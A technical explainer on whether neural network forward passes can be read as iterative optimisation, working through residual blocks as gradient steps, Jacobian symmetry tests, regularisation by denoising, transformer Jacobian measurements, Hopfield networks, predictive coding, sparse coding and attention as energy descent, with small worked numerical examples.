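# Interpreting neural network inference as iterative optimisation

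## What would it mean for a network to optimise while it runs?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a predicted next word. It works in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Researchers have often described this process as a search, in which the network starts with a rough internal state and each layer shifts it a little towards a resting point that encodes the answer. Algorithms that work like this, improving a candidate in small repeated steps to make some quantity as low as possible, are called iterative optimisation. The comparison can be exactly true of a network, roughly true or badly misleading, depending partly on what a person means by it.

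### Layers, weights and the hidden state

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as layers of connected nodes, or "neurons". Each connection has a weight, which is its strength. A node computes its value by multiplying each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adding up the products and a constant, and usually passing the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. In the report's example of an image model, the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

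A network's hidden state, written z, is the list of numbers it holds after a given layer. In a real model, z often contains thousands of numbers, and it helps to picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Each layer moves the point. It is often easier to treat a small group of layers, called a block, as one update of z. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

During training, developers show a network many examples with known answers, measure its error with a loss function (a formula that gives a high number for a bad output), and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. This is uncontroversially optimisation. Inference, the use of the finished network on new input, usually leaves the weights fixed and changes only the hidden state z from layer to layer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, mentions an exception called test-time training, in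 which a model updates its weights on each new data sample before it makes a prediction. That is optimisation during use, but of the weights, so it doesn't settle whether z descends any objective function during an ordinary forward pass.

One design choice makes the comparison tempting. In a plain layer the new numbers replace the old ones. With a residual connection, a block adds its output to the state it received:

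new z = z + F(z)

where F is whatever function the block's weights compute. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, proposed this to fix a problem with training. Their plain networks got worse with depth, even on the data they had trained on. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, a plain network of 34 layers had an error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for one of 18 layers. With residual connections the extra depth helped, and the error fell from 27.88% to 25.03%. Their hypothesis was that the best thing for many added layers to do is close to nothing, and that training can push F towards zero more easily than it can teach a stack of layers to copy its input. They call the resulting networks "easier to optimize", by which they mean that training finds good weights more readily. It is not a claim about inference.

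Soon after, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the following blocks refine it. In the older view, every layer computed a new and more abstract description. A block that adds a small correction to a running estimate looks a lot like one step of an optimiser, but it is hard to discuss how similar they are without a few definitions.

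### Steps down an energy

An energy function E takes a hidden state and returns one number. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use low energy to mark configurations that are plausible or that fit together well, and they treat inference as a search for such configurations (or as drawing samples from them). The gradient of E at z, written ∇E(z), points in the direction in which E rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. A gradient step moves z the opposite way:

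new z = z − η∇E(z)

where η is the step size.

Take a hidden state that is a single number, and let the energy be E(z) = ½(z − 3)². This is zero at z = 3 and grows on either side. Its gradient is z − 3. Starting from z = 0, where the energy is 4.5, steps of size 0.5 go like this:

| Step | z before | Gradient | Added to z | z after | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
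| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 2.625 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 2.625 | −0.375 | 0.1875 | 2.8125 | 0.018 |

Each step halves the distance to 3, which cuts the energy to a quarter of its previous value. The state gets arbitrarily close to 3 without reaching it.

Each of these steps is also a residual block. The amount added to z is −0.5(z − 3), which is 1.5 − 0.5z, so F is a linear layer with a weight of −0.5 and a constant of 1.5. The forward pass of a network with ten such blocks is exactly ten steps of gradient descent. Any energy E that has a gradient can be turned into a residual block in the same way, with F(z) = −η∇E(z). But not every residual block is a gradient descent step, because training can produce an F that is not the gradient of any function. Checking whether the matrix of the block's partial derivatives is symmetric distinguishes the two cases.

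In the table, only z changed. The weight and the constant stayed fixed, but training would change them. For example, raising the constant from 1.5 to 2 would move the resting point from 3 to 4. Some systems explicitly use descent for both inference and training. *A Gradient Estimator for Time-Varying Electrical Networks with Non-Linear Dissipation* (2021) describes one family in which the network changes its activations to lower an energy during inference, and learning uses gradient descent on the weights to lower a loss.

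The state z = 3 is a stationary point, a fixed point and an attractor, three properties that don't always occur together. It is a stationary point of the energy because the gradient there is zero. This one is a minimum, but maxima and saddles, which are shaped like a mountain pass, are also stationary points. It is a fixed point, or equilibrium, because the update leaves it unchanged. It is an attractor because nearby states move towards it under repeated updates. A set of states can also be an attractor, such as a cycle that nearby states move towards.

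Dai and Du point out that the fixed points of gradient steps are exactly the stationary points, but some of them may not be attractors. For example, the energy ¼(z² − 1)² has valleys at −1 and 1 and a hump at 0, and all three are fixed points. With the same step size of 0.5, a state that starts at 0.1 moves to 1 and one that starts at −0.1 moves to −1. Only a state at exactly 0 stays there, so 0 is not an attractor.

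Updates can converge to a fixed point without following the gradient of any energy function. Suppose z is a pair of numbers (a, b), and each update turns it into (−b/2, a/2). From (1, 0) the state goes to (0, 0.5), then to (−0.25, 0), and spirals in to (0, 0), yet no energy function has these moves as its gradient steps. Dai and Du point out that the same can happen in deep equilibrium models, which replace a stack of layers with one block and take that block's fixed point as the output. Unless the designer restricts the block, its updates need not follow the gradient of any energy, and the fixed point may not exist or may not be the only one.

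Gradient steps do not guarantee that the state settles, either. Following the gradient in continuous time comes close to guaranteeing it. *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) shows that when a state flows smoothly along the negative gradient, the energy never rises and stops falling only at a fixed point. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) adds that the resting states of such a system are stable, in that the state tends to return after a slight push. Layers, however, update the state in discrete steps, which can overshoot. With a step size of 2, the state in the first example alternates between 0 and 6 forever, at a constant energy of 4.5. With a step size of 2.5, it goes from 0 to 7.5 and then to −3.75, and the energy rises with every step even though each step follows the negative gradient.

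Repeated updates are guaranteed to settle if the update is contractive, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor. They then converge to the fixed point from any starting state, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes. The step of 0.5 in the table is contractive because it halves the distance between any two states.

In practice, people stop updating z before it settles completely. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) repeats the update until the difference between two successive states, called the fixed-point residual, is smaller than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the example stops after nine updates at about 2.994, close to the minimum at 3. But with a step size of 0.001, the first update moves z by only 0.003, so the same rule stops the process there, with z still almost 3 away from the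 minimum. A small residual can therefore mean either that z is near the minimum or that it is moving slowly.

### Five claims

The claim that a network optimises while it runs could mean any of the following, roughly in order of strength.

1. **Predictions improve with depth.** Answers decoded after later blocks tend to be better than answers decoded after earlier ones.
2. **Updates point partly down some gradient.** The move that a block makes has a component in the downhill direction of some function.
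3. **Updates are gradient steps on a stated energy.** Somebody can write E down, and the block's moves are −η∇E(z).
4. **The state settles.** Further updates would leave z where it is, or very nearly.
5. **The settled state is a good answer.**

None of these entails the next, so evidence for one cannot stand in for evidence for another, and the later sections test them separately.

Improvement with depth is the easiest to observe. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) attached a classifier after each block in the last stage of several residual image networks and found that accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. But improvement alone doesn't show that the blocks follow a gradient. A car on an assembly line also gets more complete at every station, although the order of the work isn't set by the gradient of any quantity.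 A large enough step can even lower a loss while moving in a direction that initially increases it, if the step ends past the increase at a point where the loss is lower than at the start.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also measured the angle between each block's output and the gradient of the loss, and found that on average the outputs pointed into the downhill half of the space. This is informative because a random direction would point uphill about half the time. But the condition is loose, since half of all directions satisfy it, including many that are almost perpendicular to the gradient. A gradient descent step must point directly opposite the gradient and have a length proportional to the slope.

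The claim about energies includes the word "stated" because some energy can nearly always be found after the fact. If a network computes g(x) from an input x, then ½(z − g(x))² is minimised when z equals the network's output. Every network "minimises an energy" in that sense, so the phrase is uninformative. *Beyond backpropagation* (2022) notes how easily one can redescribe a feedforward network (one that runs straight from input to output) as the equilibrium of an energy. It also defends the energy formulation as more than a rewording, partly because some energies cover computations that have no explicit layer-by-layer form. That is a fair defence, but the energy still has to predict the steps the network takes, and a minimum at the output isn't enough to do that.

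*YuriiFormer* (2026) makes a checkable claim of the bolder kind about transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. It treats attention layers, which mix information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and MLP layers, which transform each token on its own, as gradient-based updates of two energies, one for the interactions between tokens and one for each token separately.

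Exact gradient steps might still not settle, as the step sizes of 2 and 2.5 showed. An ordinary network also has a fixed number of blocks, so the forward pass can end before z has stopped moving. If the blocks have different weights, there may be no single energy that all of them lower. The list is also not a strict hierarchy, since the spiral above settles even though its steps are not gradient steps on any function.

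As for the last claim, a network's state can stop changing without being correct. In the energy with two valleys, a network that should reach 1 but starts at −0.1 settles at −1. Wrong fixed points of this kind also occur in trained models.

### An objective that does not contain the answer

The first worked example doesn't explain where the 3 came from. If 3 is the correct answer, then whoever built the block put the answer inside. A useful network has to work on inputs that nobody has answered yet, so the energy may depend only on z, the input and the weights. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) require the function in any comparison between inference and optimisation to be independent of the correct answer, because the model has no access to that answer. On their view, it would make no sense to describe a model as doing gradient descent on its loss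 function while it runs.

This is easy to fix in a toy case. If the task is to double the input x, then E(z, x) = ½(z − 2x)² depends only on z and x, and an input of 1.5 gives the resting point 3. The block now needs both z and x at every step, and deep equilibrium models already feed the input into the block at each iteration.

The condition changes how to interpret the angles that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured. Their loss compares the network's output with the true label, so computing its gradient requires the label. The researchers had the labels, but a block computes its output from the hidden state alone. Training on labelled examples can shape F until its output tends to agree with a gradient that is unavailable at inference. This learned correlation supports the claim that updates point partly down some gradient, but it leaves open whether the blocks are taking gradient steps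 on any energy computable from the input.

Ren and Liu offer a less trivial candidate for such an energy. They study the hierarchical reasoning model, a network that repeatedly passes its hidden state through the same module, mostly on very hard Sudoku puzzles. They count the surplus digits in each row, column and box of a filled-in grid, so a digit that appears three times in one row adds two to the total. The total is zero exactly when the grid is a legal Sudoku, and it can be computed without knowing the solution. They hypothesise that the model's updates implicitly lower something like this count, but caution that it would be premature to say the model actually implements an optimisation algorithm on it.

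A score of zero on this count would not guarantee a correct answer, either. The count depends only on the finished grid, and Ren and Liu note that the architecture does not force the model to preserve the puzzle's original digits. A grid that obeys every rule of Sudoku but changes one of those digits has an energy of zero, even though it solves a different puzzle.

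## When is a layer's update a gradient step?

A residual block takes a gradient step if its output F(z) equals −η∇E(z) for some energy E. Testing candidate energies one at a time can't rule this out, because the right E may be one nobody has thought of. The symmetry check mentioned earlier avoids this problem because it uses only F.

### The symmetry test

A smooth F on the whole space is the gradient of some function exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric at every state. The Jacobian is a square table of partial derivatives. Its entry in row i, column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the update changes as the j-th number in the state changes. The table is symmetric when each such entry equals the one in row j, column i.

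The Jacobian of a gradient must be symmetric because each entry is a second derivative of the energy, taken once in direction i and once in direction j, and the order makes no difference. For E = a²b, differentiating by a gives 2ab, and then by b gives 2a. Differentiating by b first gives a², and then by a also gives 2a.

The converse holds because symmetry lets us construct the energy. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) describes how to do this by moving from a reference state to z along any path and adding up how strongly the field opposes the direction of travel. Symmetry makes the total the same for every path, so it can serve as the energy at z. This energy is unique up to an added constant, as *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) states for the region around any point.

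The Jacobian must be symmetric on the whole space because a field with a symmetric Jacobian can fail to have an energy if the space has a hole. The field (−b, a)/(a² + b²) has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere except at (0, 0), where it is undefined. But its energy would have to change by 2π over a full circle around that point, when it should return to its starting value. For networks, smoothness is the more practical concern, since functions that turn negative numbers into zero have kinks. Even so, one asymmetric Jacobian at a state where F is differentiable rules out an energy.

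A layer's update is a gradient step only if its Jacobian is symmetric at every state. At each state, this means satisfying one equation if the state has two numbers, but about 8.4 million if it has 4,096. A linear block F(z) = Wz passes only if W is symmetric. Training does not generally enforce this symmetry, so designers who want the update to follow the gradient of an energy function usually build the symmetry into the weights.

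### A spiral that lowers something

Failing the test is compatible with behaviour that looks a lot like descent. Take a state z = (a, b) and the update

new z = z + 0.1Az, with A = [[−1, −2], [2, −1]]

which adds 0.1(−a − 2b) to a and 0.1(2a − b) to b. From (1, 0) the state goes to (0.9, 0.2), then to (0.77, 0.36), and spirals in to (0, 0). Its squared length, a² + b², falls from 1 to 0.85 and then to 0.7225, losing 15% at every step.

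But the off-diagonal entries of A are −2 and 2, so A is not symmetric and the field is not the gradient of any function. The field has the same counter-clockwise component everywhere on the unit circle. If it were the negative gradient of a function, that function would decrease all the way around the circle counter-clockwise and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

The squared length is a Lyapunov function of this update, a function of the state that the updates never increase. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* calls a Lyapunov function strong if it decreases whenever the state moves. One of the paper's examples is a particle moving in a potential with friction, such as a marble in a bowl. Friction reduces the marble's total energy, but the marble still rolls through the bottom and up the other side, so it isn't following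 the steepest way down.

A Lyapunov function can prove that a state settles, but it doesn't determine the path the state takes. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) gives the classical theorem for continuous time: a resting state is stable if there is a Lyapunov function around it, and nearby states converge to it if that function is strict. From (1, 0), a gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared length would go straight towards the origin, to (0.9, 0), while the spiral's step points about 63 degrees away from that direction. The spiral's step would still pass the check that Jastrzębski and colleagues applied to residual networks, because it is within 90 degrees of the downhill direction.

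The sideways motion also makes the update stable over a smaller range of step sizes. Gradient steps on half the squared length settle for any step size below 2. If the spiral's step size is raised from 0.1 to 0.4, it circles at a constant distance, and above 0.4 it moves outwards.

### Descent with a different ruler

Many practical optimisers don't take plain gradient steps either. They use

new z = z − ηP∇E(z)

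where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix: for any nonzero vector v, the vectors v and Pv point less than 90 degrees apart. This is preconditioned descent. For a small step the energy changes by about −η∇E·P∇E, which is negative unless the gradient is zero. *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026) makes the same calculation for a continuous flow, where it is exact.

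For example, let E = a² + ab + b², with gradient (2a + b, a + 2b), and let P double the gradient's second component. At (1, 0) the energy is 1 and the gradient is (2, 1), which P turns into (2, 2). With η = 0.1 the state moves to (0.8, −0.2), where the energy is 0.52. The Jacobian of this update has off-diagonal entries of −0.1 and −0.2, so the update fails the symmetry test even though it lowers E.

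P changes how distance is measured. Dividing b by √2 turns the same moves into ordinary gradient steps in the new coordinates. Surace and colleagues compare this to a mountaineer who gets a sheared map from a "wicked hotelier". The route at right angles to the contour lines on that map is not the steepest route on the ground. A hidden state has no natural units, so there is little reason to insist on Euclidean distance.

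We can still test for a fixed P, because if the same P applies at every state, all the eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian must be real. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it doesn't turn, and a complex pair means that the matrix rotates vectors in some plane. The eigenvalues of A are −1 ± 2i, so the spiral can't be gradient descent with any fixed P.

Surace and colleagues show that if P may vary with the state, motion with a smooth Lyapunov function can always be written as steepest descent on that function under some metric, except possibly at the resting states. For the spiral at (1, 0), P = [[1, −2], [−2, 5]] works. It turns the gradient (1, 0) into (1, −2), and adding −0.1 times that to the state gives (0.9, 0.2). P has to rotate as the state moves around the origin, and no choice of P is continuous at the origin. The choice isn't unique either,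 as *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) points out for its own class of systems. McLachlan and colleagues drop the requirement that the matrix be symmetric, and show that motion with a strong Lyapunov function is always a negative definite matrix times the gradient of that function, wherever that gradient isn't zero. For the spiral, that matrix is A.

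### Objectives that fit any network

With this much freedom, "the network descends an objective" can be made true of any network. The crudest such objective, discussed earlier, is the squared distance to the network's own output. Evaluating it requires running the network first, so it can't explain what the network does. The same construction works for each block separately, with the block's next state as the target.

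Surace and colleagues note that a smooth Lyapunov function always exists around a set of states that attracts nearby states. So if someone has already shown that a hidden state settles, showing that some quantity decreases adds nothing unless they could have named that quantity beforehand.

It also matters what the energy is a function of. Dai and Du treat models that generate text one token at a time as energy-based, with the energy of a text equal to the sum of its tokens' negative log conditional probabilities. This is correct, but that energy is a function of the whole text, so it doesn't imply that the blocks lower some function of the hidden state during a forward pass.

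The claim that a layer's update is a gradient step is informative if the objective meets three conditions. It must be possible to state the objective without deriving it from the update or the network's behaviour. The objective should be simpler than the network, since one that takes eight billion parameters to write down would be as hard to understand as the network itself. It must also predict something, such as the direction of the next step or where the state settles on a new input. The count of surplus digits that Ren and Liu proposed for Sudoku clearly meets the first two conditions, but whether it predicts individual updates is an empirical question.

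The ruler, P, must also be constrained. If P can vary with a state of 4,096 numbers, it contains about 8.4 million free functions, roughly as many as the symmetry test has equations. Surace and colleagues conclude that a gradient model loses predictive power unless data or some principle fixes the ruler in advance. For the brain, they suggest metabolic cost as one such principle. The hidden state of a language model has no equally obvious candidate.

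### The objective that the denoiser did not have

Image restoration offers a case where an objective met the first two conditions and then failed the third. *The Little Engine that Could* (2016), by Romano, Elad and Milanfar, proposed a way to recover clean images from blurred or noisy ones with an existing denoiser f, a program that takes a noisy image x and returns a cleaner one. The method, regularization by denoising, adds a second term to the usual penalty for disagreeing with the measurement:

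ρ(x) = ½x·(x − f(x))

The regulariser is small if the denoiser f leaves x almost unchanged. Romano and colleagues gave its gradient as x − f(x), the part of the image that the denoiser removes. With this gradient, the algorithm can run the denoiser without differentiating it. Its results in deblurring and super-resolution were state of the art.

Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, redid the differentiation and got x − ½f(x) − ½Jᵀx, where J is the Jacobian of f and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. This equals x − f(x) only if J is symmetric and slightly scaling the image scales the denoiser's output by the same factor. If J is asymmetric, choosing a different ρ doesn't help, because the Jacobian of x − f(x) is then asymmetric too, so no function has x − f(x) as its gradient.

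To estimate the Jacobian J of real denoisers, Reehorst and Schniter took 17 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, nudged each pixel up and down, and recorded how the output changed. They measured J's asymmetry by dividing the squared size of J − Jᵀ by the squared size of J. This score is 0 for a symmetric matrix, about 2 for a large matrix of independent random numbers, and at most 4.

| Denoiser | Asymmetry score |
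|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| DnCNN (neural network) | 0.017 |
| TNRD (trained) | 0.038 |
| Non-local means | 0.25 |
| BM3D | 1.22 |
| Median filter | 1.50 |

Reehorst and Schniter describe all but the first as far from symmetric. That is fair for BM3D and the median filter, but a bit strong for DnCNN, where J and Jᵀ differ by about 13% of the size of J. The claimed gradient was still badly wrong for DnCNN, mostly because the scaling condition failed. It was also wrong for wavelet thresholding, which has a symmetric Jacobian and an energy other than ρ.

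In one run with the median filter on a noisy picture of a starfish, the algorithm steadily approached its fixed point, but the cost it was supposed to minimise did not decrease. Checking only for convergence would have missed this problem. For all six denoisers, plots of the cost around the fixed point show that the minimum is elsewhere.

Reehorst and Schniter explain the method's success by arguing that x − f(x) approximates a real gradient. If a denoiser f has the smallest possible mean squared error under some model of images, x − f(x) is exactly the gradient of an energy, namely the noise variance times the negative logarithm of the probability density of noisy images. Practical denoisers only approximate this one, so their errors can make the Jacobian asymmetric even though the steps remain useful.

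Later papers reflect the correction. *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) calls the original interpretation incorrect for most real-world denoisers, and *Regularization by denoising* (2024), a Bayesian extension of the method, lists Jacobian symmetry among its assumptions.

### Jacobians of trained transformers

The same question applies to the blocks of language models. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran 1,000 text samples through each model and recorded the last token's hidden state before each block. They fed that state alone through an isolated copy of the block, differentiated the output exactly with respect to it, and averaged the 1,000 Jacobians for each layer. In Llama, each Jacobian is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

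These are Jacobians of the whole update, z + F(z), so each equals the identity matrix, which comes from the residual connection, plus R, the Jacobian of F.

Fernando and Guitchounts measure asymmetry indirectly, mainly through self-alignment, which is the overlap between the 64 input directions to which the averaged Jacobian responds most strongly and the 64 output directions in which its response is strongest. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rises from about 0.04 in layer 2 to about 0.70 in layer 29, and they describe the late layers as "near-symmetric".

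The identity matrix is perfectly symmetric, and adding it to a small update hides any asymmetry in the update, so the late blocks may not take anything close to gradient steps even though they appear to. For the spiral, A scores 3.2 on Reehorst and Schniter's scale. The full update scores 0.19 with a step size of 0.1 and 0.000016 with a step size of 0.001, although the field is exactly as rotational in each case.

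Fernando and Guitchounts checked for this. In Llama, the size of R relative to the full Jacobian declines from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so the identity makes up a growing share of the total. When they removed the identity, the self-alignment of R stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. Their measurements of OLMo before training are clearer evidence. The full Jacobians score 0.95 on average in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones, and training lowers these to 0.65 and 0.86. There is no reason to think a randomly initialised block has an energy, so a high score for the full Jacobian isn't evidence of one.

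A high self-alignment score does little to show that a matrix is symmetric. Symmetric matrices score 1, but so do all "normal" matrices, a wider class whose eigenvectors are at right angles to each other and which includes A. Fernando and Guitchounts's second measure, the Henrici departure, has the same limitation, since it is exactly 0 for A. R's low self-alignment score, however, does count against symmetry. Averaging can't explain the low score, because an average of symmetric matrices is always symmetric, so at least some of the individual Jacobians must be asymmetric.

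Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians come in complex pairs, in every model and layer. This rules out both plain gradient steps and preconditioned ones with a fixed P. They take it as a sign that transformers route information through rotations, but that seems to read too much into the number, since one would expect a similar figure from a matrix with no special structure. A matrix of this size filled with independent, normally distributed random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so about 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

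Several weaker claims are still possible. The updates could still count as descent if P varies with the state, though for the reasons above that claim is nearly empty. A more interesting possibility is that each block takes two successive gradient steps, on the separate attention and MLP energies that *YuriiFormer* proposes. The Jacobian of two successive steps involves the product of two matrices, and a product of symmetric matrices usually isn't symmetric. The measured Jacobians cover the whole block, so they can't rule this out.

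The set-up also left attention with only one token to attend to, so the results give little evidence about how a block mixes information between tokens. We know without measuring that this mixing is asymmetric, because in these models a token's update can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. Changing the first token's state can change the second token's update, but not the reverse. Any layer that passes information between tokens this way fails the symmetry test for the text as a whole, so an energy account of it has to hold the earlier tokens fixed and give each token its own energy.

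Finally, Fernando and Guitchounts did not compare the blocks' outputs with the gradient of any particular loss. A block can fail the symmetry test at every state and still improve the prediction each time, just as the spiral gets closer to the origin with every step.

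## Which networks are built to minimise an energy as they run?

Some designers write down an energy first and derive the network's layers from it, so the layers descend that energy by design. To do this, they have to restrict the weights. Often, the matrix that carries signals back must be the transpose of the one that carries them forward.

### Hopfield networks

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Its state z is a list of units, each +1 or −1, and its energy, as *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives it in matrix form, is

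E(z) = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The energy is low when units with a positive connection agree and units with a negative connection disagree. To update unit i, the network adds up its inputs, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ, and sets zᵢ to the sign of hᵢ.

If the weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ) and no unit connects to itself, changing zᵢ by Δ changes the energy by −Δhᵢ. The update only moves zᵢ towards the sign of hᵢ, so Δ and hᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls with each flip. There are finitely many states, so the flipping has to stop.

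The argument fails without symmetry because the energy depends on both the incoming and the outgoing weights of unit i, while the update uses only the incoming ones. For example, if unit 1 copies unit 2 and unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, updating them in turn cycles the pair through all four of its states forever, so no energy can fall at every flip. The argument also requires units to update one at a time. Two units with a positive connection and opposite values will swap those values forever if both update at once.

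To store the pattern (1, 1, −1), the designer sets each wᵢⱼ to the product of the pattern's i-th and j-th entries. The pattern then has an energy of −3, and the damaged copy (1, −1, −1) has an energy of 1. Unit 2 receives an input of 2 and flips to +1, which restores the pattern. To store several patterns, the designer adds up their weights, which also creates unintended resting states. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) gives a capacity of only about 0.138 patterns per unit if small errors are acceptable.

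These updates lower a stated energy, but they aren't gradient steps, since a unit can't move a little.

### Predictive coding

Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex does use gradient steps. In their model, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and the prediction errors travel upwards. A simplified version with two levels and linear predictions has the energy

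E = ½‖x − W₁z₁‖² + ½‖z₁ − W₂z₂‖²

where x is the input and the double bars mean length. Write e₀ for the first error, x − W₁z₁, and e₁ for the second, z₁ − W₂z₂. The gradient steps are

new z₁ = z₁ + η(W₁ᵀe₀ − e₁)
new z₂ = z₂ + ηW₂ᵀe₁

The error from below pushes z₁ towards values that predict the input better, while z₁'s own error pulls it towards the value the level above predicts. The errors must travel up through W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀ, the transposes of the matrices that carry the predictions down. If the upward weights could differ from these transposes, the updates would generally stop being gradient steps on E. Rao and Ballard's full model adds a nonlinearity and penalties on large activities, and it learns its weights by descending the same energy more slowly.

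Many later predictive coding networks for classification reverse the direction, so that each layer predicts the next, starting from the input. At inference, only the input is fixed, so the minimum energy is zero and occurs exactly at the values that an ordinary forward pass computes. The energy matters during training, when the label is also fixed, but at inference it is close to the kind of objective that could be defined for any network.

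### Learned sparse coding

Sparse coding describes an input x as a combination of a few columns of a dictionary matrix D. The state z lists how much of each column to use, and the energy is

E(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, which favours states with many zeros. It has a kink at zero, so the standard shrinkage algorithm treats the two terms separately. It takes a gradient step on the first term and then moves every number towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero:

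new z = shrink(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz), ηλ)

If η is small enough, this never raises E. Multiplying out the bracket gives

new z = shrink(Az + Bx, θ), with A = I − ηDᵀD, B = ηDᵀ and θ = ηλ

This is a network layer, with a linear map of the state, a linear map of the input and a simple nonlinearity. Gregor and LeCun noticed this in 2010. They took a small, fixed number of these layers and trained A, B and θ to bring the last layer's output close to the code that the slow algorithm would eventually reach. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) traces the literature on unrolled optimisation, where a network's layers are the iterations of an optimisation algorithm, back to this work.

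Training breaks the link to E because it adjusts A, B and θ separately, whereas the original algorithm computes all three from the same D, λ and η. Take a dictionary with the single entry 1, λ = 1 and an input of 3. E is lowest at z = 2, and from zero the shrinkage algorithm with η = 0.5 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. A trained two-layer network can do better. With A = 0.5 and B = θ = 2/3, it goes to 1.33 and then to exactly 2, and it reaches the exact minimum for every input above 1. But a third copy of the layer would move z to 2.33, raising E from 2.5 to 2.56, and further copies would move it towards 2.67.

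In this example the layers still descend an energy, but a different one whose minimum is in the wrong place. In higher dimensions they descend an energy only if A happens to stay symmetric. A learned layer can therefore produce good answers at the depth it was trained for and bad ones if it keeps running. The network quickly approximates the result of an optimisation rather than performing one.

### Attention as a step towards stored patterns

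An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of a token's query with each available key and uses the softmax function to turn these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then averages the values using these weights.

Ramsauer and colleagues derived almost the same operation from a Hopfield network with continuous states. The columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns x₁ to x_N, and the energy of a state z is, up to a constant,

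E(z) = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·z) + ½‖z‖²

The first term is low when z points the same way as at least one pattern, and the second stops z from growing without limit. Their update is

new z = X softmax(βXᵀz)

The gradient of E is z − X softmax(βXᵀz), so the update is a gradient descent step with a step size of exactly 1. A step that large can overshoot on some functions, but this one never increases E. The first term of E is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent at the current z. Replacing that term with its tangent gives an upper bound that equals E at the current z, and the update moves to the minimum of that bound.

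Suppose the patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, and the state starts at z = 0.5. With β = 3, the first two updates move the state to 0.905 and then 0.991, close to the first pattern. With β = 0.5, they move it to 0.245 and then 0.122, and further updates bring it closer to 0, the average of the two patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy always converges to its value at a stationary point, which may be a saddle. They also prove that one update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern that differs clearly from the others.

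Treating the keys as the patterns and the query as the state gives attention. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* notes that the match is exact for one attention head with identity projection matrices. A transformer also multiplies the result by a learned value matrix, and for most choices of that matrix the output no longer follows the gradient of E.

*Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) points out a bigger difference. In the Hopfield network the patterns stay fixed while z moves, but in a transformer's self-attention every token is both a state and a pattern, and all the tokens move at once. A proof that updating one token lowers the energy when the patterns are fixed doesn't cover this case.

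### One energy for a whole transformer layer

Yang and colleagues looked for an energy defined over all the tokens together. They list four obstacles: tokens interact with each other, attention and MLP layers are different kinds of operation, the activation functions are nonlinear, and trained weight matrices are asymmetric.

For the interactions they propose

E₁ = −Σᵢⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½Σᵢ‖yᵢ‖²

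where yᵢ is the hidden state of token i. The first term pulls tokens together and the second pulls them towards zero. Their Theorem 3.1 is about the update

new yᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼ exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ βⱼ exp(yᵢ·yⱼ), with βⱼ = exp(−½‖yⱼ‖²)

This is softmax attention with an extra factor βⱼ, which cancels if all the tokens have the same length. (*Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) needs a similar condition. It treats each token as a spring that pulls on the state, and recovers attention if the mapped tokens lie on a hypersphere.) According to the theorem, the update never raises E₁ and leaves it unchanged only at a stationary point.

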